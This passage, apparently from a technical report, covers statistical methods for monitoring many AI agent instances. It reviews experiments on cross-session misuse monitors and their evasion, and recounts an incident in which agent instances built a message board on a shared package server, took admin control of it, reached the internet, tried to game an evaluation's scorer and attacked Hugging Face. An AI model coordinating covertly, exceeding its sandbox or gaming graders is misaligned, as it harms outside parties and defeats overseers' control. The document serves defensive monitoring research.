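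The better rule for detection depends on how the harm is distributed. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams of data in which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed, keeping the total strength of the change the same. Methods that discount weak evidence detected the change fastest when few streams changed, because they kept out noise from the others. They lost this advantage as more streams changed. By analogy, a top-*k* rule should suit harm that shows in a few records, and a full sum harm that leaves a faint trace in most of them. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one method of each kind in parallel.

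### Large harmless clusters

Because only the highest scores count, a large cluster can meet the top-*k* rule by chance. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score 0.6 or more, and five such scores trigger a review. The table shows how often a harmless cluster would have five or more if the scores were independent.

| Harmless requests in the cluster | Expected scores of 0.6 or more | Chance of at least five |
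|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 5 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97% |

Five high scores are strong evidence in a cluster of 20 and practically none in a cluster of 1,000.

One correction is to scale the requirement with cluster size. If *n* is the number of requests and *p* the usual share of high scores, the operator can expect *np* high scores by chance and require three standard deviations more, or *np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 1,000 requests and *p* = 1%, the requirement is 20 high scores, which a harmless cluster reaches about 0.3% of the time. The drawback is that a small harmful effort can go undetected in a large cluster. Five high-scoring harmful requests would raise the expected number from 10 to 15, still well below 20.

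Another correction is to count low scores as evidence against harm, as CUSUM does. Suppose harm would raise the share of high scores from 1% to 5%. Each high score then adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to the total, and each lower score subtracts 0.04. If ten high scores are spread evenly over 1,000 requests, the 99 lower scores after each one subtract about 4.1, so the total returns to zero before the next. Five high scores within twenty requests bring the total to about 7.4. This method finds a burst that scaling would hide in a large cluster, but it misses a harmful effort whose steps are far apart.

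Both corrections depend on knowing *p*, which varies by subject. Perhaps 20% of harmless requests about security testing would score 0.6 or more, so a cluster of 30 harmless requests would contain six of them on average. The operator should therefore estimate *p* separately for each subject. It shouldn't rely only on the cluster it is judging, because a harmful effort in that cluster would raise the baseline it is compared against.

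### Thousands of clusters at once

False alarms that are rare in each cluster can be common across a company. Suppose the company's 200,000 actions a day fall evenly into 5,000 clusters, so each cluster gets 40. If each cluster's CUSUM total raises a false alarm once every 10,000 actions on average, each cluster has one every 250 days, but the company has 20 a day. If the company has one harmful effort a week, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

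Raising *h* from 9.2 to 13.8 would reduce this to one false alarm every five days. But it would increase the average number of harmful actions before an alarm from 60 to 90, and a harmful effort may not contain that many. This is an example of the multiple-testing problem, in which a monitor that checks more places needs stronger evidence in each.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the clusters. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 clusters to 5% in one round of checks, each cluster's chance must be at most 0.001%. This is strict, and an operator might reasonably accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are correct. The expected share of alarms that are false is called the false discovery rate.

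The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls that rate. For each cluster, the monitor calculates a *p*-value, the chance that a harmless cluster would look at least as suspicious. It ranks the clusters from smallest *p*-value to largest, then finds the last one whose *p*-value is at most its rank × *q* / 5,000, where *q* is the acceptable false discovery rate. It flags that cluster and all those ranked before it. With *q* = 10%, a single suspicious cluster needs a *p*-value of 0.00002 or less. If ten clusters stand out, all ten are flagged as long as the largest of their *p*-values is at most 0.0002. This could help when one effort is spread over several neighbouring clusters.

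The usual procedure is designed for a single round of tests, but a monitor checks its clusters continuously. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this creates a conflict between having a finite average wait for a false alarm and limiting the false discovery rate. Suppose nothing harmful ever happens, and the operator acts at the first alarm. If the average wait for a false alarm is finite, that alarm will eventually come, and every cluster it flags will be harmless. The false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, even if the average wait was 10,000 observations.

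Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose measuring error relative to how long the monitor has been running. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% and expects to watch for 30 days before reporting would set the limit at 0.1/30, or about 0.0033 per day. That limit also guarantees an average of at least 300 days before the first false alarm if nothing harmful happens. Their procedures meet such a limit without requiring the streams to be independent, which matters for clusters full of work by the same model. The procedures require each stream's measure of evidence to remain valid when the decision to stop depends on all the other streams, so badly calibrated suspicion scores would still break the guarantee.

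The cross-instance judge makes the problem easier, because an alarm from the scoring rule only leads to a review. If the rule sends the judge 20 harmless clusters a day and the judge clears 95% of them, one false alarm a day remains. But the judge gets the most suspicious records from the most suspicious clusters, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary transcripts will probably underestimate how often it flags harmless work.

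### The question for the judge

Brown and colleagues instructed their judge not to refuse a request merely because the records mention vulnerabilities, security competitions or patching. They told it to treat the suspicion scores as hints and to state whether its main evidence comes from one session or several. They also warned it that the policy may block legitimate defensive work and that false positives can do harm.

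The judge must also give extra weight to repetition across sessions. This is sensible when one person controls the accounts, but repetition also has innocent causes. For example, the requests from the forty developers checking one flaw are explained at least as well by a public announcement of the flaw as by an attack. The system clusters records because they are similar, so their similarity shouldn't count again as evidence of a common plan.

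Bayes' rule suggests that the operator should ask how much more likely the records would be under a harmful plan than if separate people were doing ordinary work. Asking only whether the records fit a harmful plan is less useful, because almost any set of security requests fits one. *SafeDream* provides indirect evidence for making this comparison explicit. When a conversation is ambiguous, that system simulates how the conversation might continue with harmful requests and with harmless ones, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. When Yan and colleagues removed the harmless simulations, false positives rose from 7.9% to 25.6%, and the warnings came slightly later. Their system uses a small prediction model, so a judge that follows written instructions may not benefit as much.

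To make the comparison, the judge needs to know how the monitor chose the records. "The 5 highest scores out of 1,000" and "5 out of 20" are very different evidence, even if the five texts are identical. It should also know how often harmless work on the same subject gets such scores. The operator could then ask it to:

- write the most plausible innocent explanation that covers all the records together, as well as the most plausible harmful one;
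- name the details that one explanation predicts and the other doesn't, such as one instance using another's output, or several accounts working on a system that none of them owns;
- say which missing record would best decide between the two, so that the monitor can retrieve it;
- allow the request if the two explanations fit about equally well, since harmless groups are so much more common.

The judge's verdict isn't independent of the scores that led to the review. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini both to score single requests and to judge the collected evidence, so a phrase that misled it the first time could mislead it again. A judge from another model family should help somewhat. Seeing the scores may also influence how the judge reads the records, so the operator could test whether it does better without the scores.

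Actions can break an operator's rules even when the explanation for them is innocent. In the survey case, the innocent explanation is almost certainly true, but the files in the folder still break the company's promise. A judge asked only whether the records form an attack would correctly say no and leave the files where they are. The judge should therefore be asked separately whether the actions together have produced something the operator forbids, whatever anyone intended. If so, the right response is to move a file, and there is no need to suspend an account.

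## How much memory improved detection in tests

In the most direct test of whether memory helps, Brown and colleagues gave the same traffic to their clustering monitor, which has memory, and to a single-transcript monitor. The clustering monitor caught moderately more harmful efforts, but both monitors refused a good deal of harmless work.

### The main experiment

Each harmful effort, which the paper calls a campaign, was one cybersecurity task split across several user accounts. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, two public sets of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b directed each campaign, and GPT-5.2 did the work in separate contexts. The monitors could read only GPT-5.2's transcripts.

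The single-transcript monitor and the monitor with memory both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, throughout, so the monitor with memory had no advantage from a better model. The policy was to refuse the exploit exercises but allow ordinary programming and defensive security work. The exercises only stood in for real attacks, and the researchers don't argue that companies should refuse such exercises.

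The harmless traffic came from existing records of coding agents and web chats. The researchers mixed the campaigns' conversations at random into 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones (for example, 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones). The researchers tested 50 divided tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic.

The last column of the table converts each false positive rate into refusals per million harmless conversations.

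| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | with memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 10 times | single-transcript | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 100 times | with memory | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 times | single-transcript | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 times | with memory, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |
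| 100 times | single-transcript, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |

With 10 times as much harmless traffic, the monitor with memory caught 6 to 12 percentage points more campaigns than the single-transcript monitor at a similar false positive rate. With 100 times as much, it caught about 11 points more at the same false positive rate. Memory helped most at high recall. To catch 85% of campaigns, the single-transcript monitor had to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor with memory.

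Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of memory narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table shows part of this. The monitor with memory reached 87.2% recall at a 3.09% false positive rate in the lighter traffic, but 85.0% recall at 4.30% in the heavier traffic. This would be expected if larger clusters contain more high scores by chance. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the advantage could be smaller still.

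The differences also amount to only a few of the 50 tasks. Eleven points is five or six tasks, and six points is three. A recall of 75% measured on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. The comparison is more reliable than that figure suggests because both monitors were tested on the same tasks. But the five repetitions add less reliability than they seem to, because they changed the harmless traffic but reused the same tasks.

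### Campaigns and conversations

Recall in this experiment is the share of campaigns caught, and a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. A campaign with many conversations therefore gives the monitor many chances to catch it. The false positive rate is instead the share of harmless conversations that contain a refusal.

A monitor that refused 2.72% of all conversations at random would catch about 24% of campaigns of ten conversations (1 − 0.9728¹⁰) and 56% of campaigns of thirty. A recall of 75% at that false positive rate is well above chance for campaigns of this size, but it doesn't mean the monitor detected three quarters of the harmful conversations.

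The counting may also help explain why the single-transcript monitor caught only about 20% of divided tasks in a preliminary test but had 75% recall in the main experiment. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, and the tests also used different sets of tasks. The main experiment is the better guide to what memory adds because it compares the two monitors directly.

Detecting a campaign does not necessarily stop it. If the monitor blocks the eighth request out of ten, the first seven have already gone through, and the last two may still get through from other accounts. The operator has to use the alarm to find the other requests.

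Suppose a service has a million harmless conversations and ten campaigns. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, either monitor refuses 14,700 harmless conversations. That is about 2,200 for each campaign the monitor with memory catches, and about 2,700 for each one the single-transcript monitor catches. At the looser setting, the monitor with memory catches two more campaigns, but it refuses about 5,100 harmless conversations for each campaign it catches.

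### Time to detection and latency

At the looser setting, with 85.0% recall and 4.30% false positives, Brown and colleagues report a time to detection of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the single-transcript monitor. Memory therefore reduced the time to detection by about 32%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that its monitor catches campaigns about 30% earlier.

The 37.2-step figure comes from a setting with only 68.3% recall, and the sentence that should give that setting's false positive rate is incomplete. The researchers also count a missed campaign at its full length, so a monitor that misses fewer campaigns will tend to get a better time even if it catches none of them sooner. The 32% therefore mixes fewer misses with faster detection. The paper labels the measure TTD₉₉ in one place and TTD₉₀ in another without explaining either subscript, so it is unclear whether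 the figures describe typical campaigns or the slowest ones.

The monitor with memory took little longer than the single-transcript monitor for about 99% of requests. Most of the extra delay occurred in the remaining 1%, where the system called the cross-instance judge.

A delay that affects 1% of requests can affect most instances. If an instance takes 200 actions a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a slow check, about 87% of instances will have at least one slow check each day. The true share is probably lower because suspicious requests tend to cluster.

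### The red-team exercise

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) that contained text meant to mislead the judge, and all 29 sessions in which one conversation contained every piece of a divided task. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

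These catch rates are hard to compare with the recall figures. They count sessions instead of campaigns, the monitor changed during the exercise, and the paper gives no false positive rate for it.

In the exercise, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then stopped rising. This suggests that memory helps because other sessions provide evidence that a longer transcript of one conversation does not.

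Brown and colleagues were surprised to find the same pattern for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into answering a request it should refuse. The red team reused variants of the same attempt, even after changing user IDs, and the judge could read several variants together. But six people making more than 100,000 attempts leave an unusual amount of related evidence, much more than someone making a dozen attempts would.

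### What the experiment doesn't settle

The harmless traffic may have been too easy to tell apart from attacks. Records of coding agents and web chats probably contain little security testing, which is the legitimate work most likely to be clustered with an attack. A security company's false positive rate could therefore be much higher than the rate in the table.

The monitor with memory also has more settings, including the thresholds for joining and merging clusters and for calling the judge. The researchers tuned these on separate data, but each result for this monitor comes from a different combination of settings. Choosing the best of many combinations after seeing the results would inflate the results of the monitor with more settings. An operator would have to pick one combination in advance.

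It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the other transcripts. The judge gave suspicious requests a second reading, which they didn't get from the single-transcript monitor, so some of the gain may have come from the rereading. A judge that reread the same requests without the retrieved evidence would have been a useful control. The red-team results suggest that the evidence helped, but they don't show how much.

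The experiment covers one kind of harm and one small monitor model. A newer model might catch more from single transcripts, leaving less for memory to add, but it might also make better use of the evidence memory supplies. Results from an earlier benchmark give some support to the second possibility.

### Memories organised by user

Before the clustering paper, its lead author, Davis Brown, had tested a simpler memory in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumed that a provider can trace every request to a stable user account. Its monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and showed them to a judge.

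The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The harmful requests were pieces of biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse. The harmless ones were pieces of questions from a related dataset that those models almost always answer. This made the harmless requests harder to tell apart from the harmful ones than ordinary traffic would have been.

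With Llama-3-70B as the judge, memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With Llama Guard 3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such pieces, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers think the difference arose because the larger model makes better use of examples in its context. Two models are limited evidence, but an operator with a strong judge may gain more from memory than the GPT-4.1 mini results suggest.

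The researchers also tested a window of each user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 of them. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the window. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead worked better. But when a large enough share of requests were harmless, false positives rose considerably for every classifier they tested.

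*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) replaces the list of suspicious requests with a ledger of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of harm. After every session, the monitor marks the components that the session produced, and they stay marked from then on. The monitor flags the user when the marked components reach a set fraction of those listed for any one harm. If a harm has four components and the fraction is 75%, the monitor flags the user once three have been produced, however many sessions that takes.

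Harmless sessions and duplicate sessions add nothing to such a ledger. Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, with some material from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. One that compressed earlier sessions became worse at separating harmful users from harmless ones when harmless sessions diluted the evidence or duplicates filled its memory.

One weakness of the ledger is that it can only grow, so a customer who does legitimate security work for years might eventually collect every component on the list. The method also requires experts to list the harm beforehand, and this version works only within one user ID.

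### Requests that no account connects

*TwinGate*, the monitor by Sun and colleagues with the specially trained embedding, does not use user IDs. Its false positive rate of under 0.2% is far lower than the rates in the main experiment, but it is measured per request, so the chance of at least one wrong block is higher over a long conversation. In the version that needed only one match, the first correct block came on average at request 2.65 of a divided goal.

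*TwinGate*'s detection stayed close to its best level when its store had room for only a quarter of all requests and merged similar ones, but declined noticeably at 15%. The researchers also trained it without data from one of the three models they used to split goals into pieces, and it performed only slightly worse on that model's pieces. This makes it less likely that *TwinGate* had merely learned to recognize how those particular models split goals.

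*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. The Johns Hopkins group, which includes two of *TwinGate*'s authors, adapted several monitors with memory to a common test, including *TwinGate* and one that followed the clustering design of Brown and colleagues. The test used 91 harmful programming tasks, each divided among accounts that the service couldn't connect, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A monitor could block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

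With the settings chosen to respect the limits, neither the adapted clustering monitor nor *TwinGate* blocked any requests in the final evaluation, so they stopped none of the harmful tasks. The best monitor that met both limits on the main set of test tasks stopped about 2.4% of those tasks.

This doesn't show that the original experiment was wrong. The false-positive limits were stricter than any Brown and colleagues reported, although the two papers count false positives in different units. The adapted judges also read only the first 400 characters of each text, so for nearly all the matched harmless requests they never reached the actual request. The tasks were also synthetic.

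The test's design also made it almost impossible for a monitor to succeed using the text alone. The harmful and harmless requests asked for the same things and differed only in whether one person would later combine the answers. The adapted clustering monitor's score separated requests for the relevant code from ordinary traffic very well, with an AUC of 0.97. After the researchers removed a telltale phrase from the harmless requests, its AUC for separating harmful from harmless requests was 0.50, no better than chance.

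Even with perfect information about what each request provided, a reference monitor had to block about 22% of the matched harmless requests to stop all the tasks. A second reference monitor, which also had information about who would receive the answers, stopped every task without blocking any harmless requests. These results strongly support recording where an agent's output goes.

### Tests closer to an operator's own agents

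A company that runs its own instances can often record events that the Johns Hopkins monitors could not, such as one instance reading a file that another wrote. The Johns Hopkins proofs explicitly exclude such execution traces. The company therefore has reason to expect better results with its own agents than a public service gets with unconnected accounts, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents the closest benchmark. It gives agents seven workplace roles, such as customer support or software deployment, with written rules for what each may do. It compares three ways of finding violations that develop over several sessions: judging each session separately, giving one model the complete log of incoming messages, and giving the same model a memory of the 50 most important fragments.

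The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios, and 12 scenarios in the second set contain harm that is visible only across sessions. Recall fell by about half on the second set for both the session judge and the full-log reader, even though the logs fit comfortably in the context window. Only the monitor with a 50-entry memory maintained its recall, and it did best on both sets. This is consistent with the evidence that models miss things in long inputs, and it suggests that a monitor can detect more harm by keeping selected entries than by reading the full log.

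The benchmark is too small to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere. It used only Claude models with unoptimised prompts, and Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, says the scores don't support claims about rates on real traffic. Hills and colleagues studied a side task spread over several pieces of work, which is closer to an operator's worry about its own agent, but their study doesn't cover many instances acting together.

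None of these experiments measured detection on an operator's live traffic or tested instances that had begun to coordinate without a hostile user. Copies of one model phrase things similarly, which could make such instances easier to cluster but could also raise false positives among copies doing honest work. An operator therefore can't predict from the experiments with hostile users whether its own monitor's recall would be higher or lower.

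## Detecting instances that coordinate through shared systems

Two instances can affect each other without a direct connection. If one saves a file where the other will look, the other may act on it, even if the first never meant anybody to read it. A monitor that watches only for messages between instances will miss this.

### Traces and leaks

This kind of influence is called "stigmergy", which means coordination through traces left in the environment. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build without a leader. When a termite drops a pellet of soil, other termites become more likely to drop theirs in the same place, and a pillar grows. People also coordinate this way, for instance when a programmer finds a half-finished change in a code repository and completes it without talking to whoever started it.

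Computer scientists have treated the same phenomenon as a leak to be stopped. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. Blocking its messages isn't enough, because the program can also write to storage that others read, or affect things not designed to carry information, such as how busy the computer is. Lampson called the second kind of channel covert. He also pointed out that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. An agent instance in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, is a confined program, so any package server it may call must be either trusted or confined.

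### Messages, guesses and habits

When many instances start doing the same unusual thing, they may have communicated, or they may be copies of one model that independently had the same idea about the same task. A third explanation is tacit coordination, in which instances adjust to one another without sending messages. They might react to traces that others left by accident, or guess what the others will do. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Copies of one model may be good at such guesses, because each can predict the others from what it would do itself.

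An operator can tell these explanations apart by rerunning the same tasks under changed conditions. In one set of runs, each instance gets a private copy of the shared system, so nothing other instances write can reach it. In another set, the operator also tells each instance that no others are running.

| Cause of the behaviour | With private copies | With private copies, and told that it is alone |
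|---|---|---|
| Messages or accidental traces | mostly stops | mostly stops |
| Guesses about other instances | continues | mostly stops |
| Same model and same task | continues | continues |

The results may not fit the table neatly, since several causes can operate together and an instance may not believe what the operator tells it. The runs also can't distinguish a message from an accidental trace. To tell them apart, the operator has to check whether the entry had any use other than being read by another instance. A saved chart has other uses, but a request addressed to "anyone with the voucher table" doesn't. The writer's reasoning, if recorded, may also show what the entry was for.

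### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of unsanctioned coordination happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of these investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and mainly studied the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

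OpenAI trained and tested its agents in sandboxes. To let them install software without contacting public sites, it ran a package server called Artifactory inside its research network, and many instances used the same login. On 12 May, an instance in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other instances found notes like this and began adding their own requests and replies. The shared login allowed them to write to the server, so they didn't have to break into anything.

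Some of this coordination was stigmergy, Grassé's term for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. When OpenAI later reviewed its training runs, it found that some instances had written notes to shared systems as a memory aid or to test something. Other instances found the notes and sometimes inferred that they were not alone. Wijk and colleagues describe how coordination began similarly in July, when instances noticed one another's package downloads on the server before any of them tried to communicate.

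By 26 May, some instances had reached the internet, partly with the help of information from the message board. Around that time, an internal team saw an instance using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose instances were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the instances' heavy use made the server unavailable. The next day, responders found that instances had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with an empty one, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

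The resumed runs used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The set includes 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of instances, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent. On 8 July, instances began leaving messages on the new server.

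OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The instance that posted the 23:00 message had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create entries on the server, so the 16:01 entry was probably its first test.

Three hours after the first message, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 instances had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instances were mainly looking for information about how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

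OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, because a security tool reported unusual requests about identities and access rights. Responders began stopping the evaluation that afternoon. On 20 July, they found evidence linking it to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

### Signals that nobody put together

The alert of 19 July was far from the first sign of trouble.

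| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Instances leave requests on the package server and others reply | none reported |
| About 26 May | A team observes use of the board and forbidden internet access | none reported |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board | the run continues |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, and responders find that instances control it | a new server, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
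| 8–9 July | 53 instances post 1,188 messages in three hours | none reported |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds of instances turn to the same outside target | none reported |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual access requests | responders stop the evaluation |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand, because the responders had already found the board. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The tool had detected apparent hacking, and the responders plausibly thought the alert was explained once they traced it to a test of hacking. A record of the May observation would have shown them that the same behaviour had already appeared in unrelated training runs, where a hacking test couldn't explain it.

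Some staff also lacked information that others had. OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or what the communication meant. On-call staff had learned of the board more than a week earlier. The responders fixed the flaw that had given instances control of the server, which was a sensible response to a break-in, but they didn't examine the coordination between instances.

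OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and might have detected the coordination directly, but it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on training and evaluation runs. None of the instances alerted a human either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an instance considered doing so.

Replacing the server on 6 July cleared the old messages but did not undo the effects of training. OpenAI reports that the instances that set up the July board ran a model trained while the earlier board existed, and that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. A monitor that started each run with an empty memory, or relied on what was still on the server, would have treated the July board as new. The monitor therefore needs to store a short record of each model's past incidents separately from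 the systems it watches, and keep it even after every instance involved has stopped.

With such a record, the 27 June alert would have been the second known sighting of a board, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### OpenAI's claim about its guardrails

OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The evaluation ran without them to measure what the models could do. The argument relies on several systems, and the evidence for each supports a narrower claim.

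The first is a set of classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' high-risk output in ExploitGym. But producing such output was the assigned task, so the classifiers would also have flagged an instance that worked honestly and alone. They could have prevented the incident by blocking the evaluation itself, but that doesn't show they can recognise coordination. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but they didn't assess this.

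The second is the set of instructions and software around the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In preliminary experiments, these could reduce the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task to less than 1% of the usual level. This is prevention rather than detection. A rate per instance can also be misleading when instances share what they find. If 1,000 instances would otherwise have broken in, up to ten still might. On the July board, one instance posted working Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds of others later joined the attack.

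The third, called auto-review, is closer to a monitor. A second model reads tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested transcript from the incident. If that result holds for the roughly 700 attacking instances, auto-review would almost certainly have raised at least one alarm. But OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it tested or the false positive rate. That rate could be high because many legitimate actions in a hacking test look dangerous.

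The result also provides no evidence about the message board. Instances could post there with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so a system that reviews only calls with elevated permissions might have let every message through.

OpenAI also says that a system it expanded after the incident, which reads the reasoning models write before they act, would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, because the reasoning was often explicit. One instance that discovered the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could have flagged that sentence without any memory. But OpenAI published no test results for the claim and had already studied these transcripts closely. A fairer test would mix ordinary runs with incidents that nobody had consulted while improving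 the monitor.

Even a correct alarm may achieve little, as happened on 27 June. To address this, OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts from this system requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity found on 27 June was real, so this rule would have required a pause. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination across agents and runs.

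After the first alarm, a monitor with memory would have linked the flagged transcript, in which one instance found a message board, to the others. Together, the transcripts would have shown 53 instances posting within three hours, which is much harder to dismiss as an oddity of one run.

### Watching the shared system

A monitor can also start by examining the server itself. A package server has a narrow purpose, so its expected contents are relatively easy to describe. The part of the server that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million belonged to messages and files that instances had sent one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate from an initial inspection that less than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use.

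A simple check could therefore have compared new entries with the packages that instances were supposed to install, without needing a language model to judge intentions. It might also have given an early warning. If the times in the two accounts refer to the same instance, the first unusual entry appeared about seven hours before the first message.

The server's records can show that somebody wrote an entry but not why, and a shared login hides which instance it was. A transcript shows what one instance wrote but not who read it later. Wijk and colleagues combined the two. They took 100 random messages from the board and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more, they found an instance that had probably written the message, either directly or through a script, and they could not trace the last one.

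This worked well, but it happened weeks later, and the investigators had to estimate when each action occurred because the transcripts didn't record it. A monitor can make the same connections while the instances are running if each instance has its own login and the server logs both reads and writes.

An operator has to watch every shared system that instances can change, including those that nobody thinks of as a place for messages, because it does not know beforehand which ones they will use. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server, but the operator learned where that board was only after investigating. Some instances had also set up another board on the same server about five hours before the main one, and others passed files through outside services.

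### A small write–read graph

A write–read graph is a provenance graph that keeps only the instances as nodes. The monitor draws an arrow from one instance to another when the second reads something the first wrote.

Suppose four instances are working on staff surveys. Instance A makes charts, B translates the questions, and C sends vouchers. Instance D also sends vouchers, but for a different survey with its own folder. A leaves a note asking for C's voucher table.

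| Time | Instance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | writes a note in the survey folder |
| 10:04 | B | reads the note |
| 10:06 | C | reads the note |
| 10:07 | C | writes its voucher table to the survey folder |
| 10:09 | A | reads the voucher table |
| 10:11 | D | writes a voucher table to its own folder |

This log gives three arrows: A → B and A → C through the note, and C → A through the table. D has none. A search by meaning would probably group C and D because their tables look alike, but D neither read the note nor wrote anything that the others read. We would expect the same model to produce a similar table when doing the same kind of task.

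An arrow shows only that one instance could have influenced another. To find the messages that mattered, Wijk and colleagues had a model score each important read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it did. For some charts, they squared the scores so that large changes counted for more.

In the example, B reads the note and carries on translating, so A → B might score 1. C interrupts its work to share a table, so A → C might score 4, or 16 when squared. A then uses the table to match survey replies to staff numbers, so C → A might score 5, or 25 when squared. The two arrows between A and C have a combined weight of 41, compared with 1 for the arrow to B. They also form a loop, in which A asks, C answers, and A uses the answer. Such a loop would be hard to explain by a shared habit.

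The graph also shows influence that passes through several instances. In July, one instance became a major coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Many recipients then passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen instances and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. A monitor that recorded only direct exchanges would underestimate the coordinator's role.

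In a large system, the raw graph soon contains too many arrows. If 100 instances post on a board and 500 others each read the whole board, the graph has 50,000 arrows, most of them meaningless. By the evening of 9 July, the main board's top-level listing alone had reached 14 megabytes. The monitor can narrow the graph by looking for details that a reader later used and could not have got elsewhere, such as a file name or an unusual number. It can also use replies. Wijk and colleagues identified 24,778 messages addressed to a particular instance or replying to one, and they suspect the true number is much higher.

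The text of a message may be a poor guide to its importance. The investigators often found that instances seemed to understand messages that gave an outsider too little context. They suggest that copies of one model, working on similar tasks, may share enough background to fill the gaps. A cross-instance judge from another model family may lack that background and dismiss such a message as meaningless, so the judge should also see what the instance that read the message did before and after reading it.

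### Comparison with isolated runs

Instance D did similar work without reading the note and used its own folder. This hints that C would not have put its table in the survey folder without the note, but D is only one case. Running the voucher task many times with private copies of the file system would show how often C's behaviour occurs when no note can reach it.

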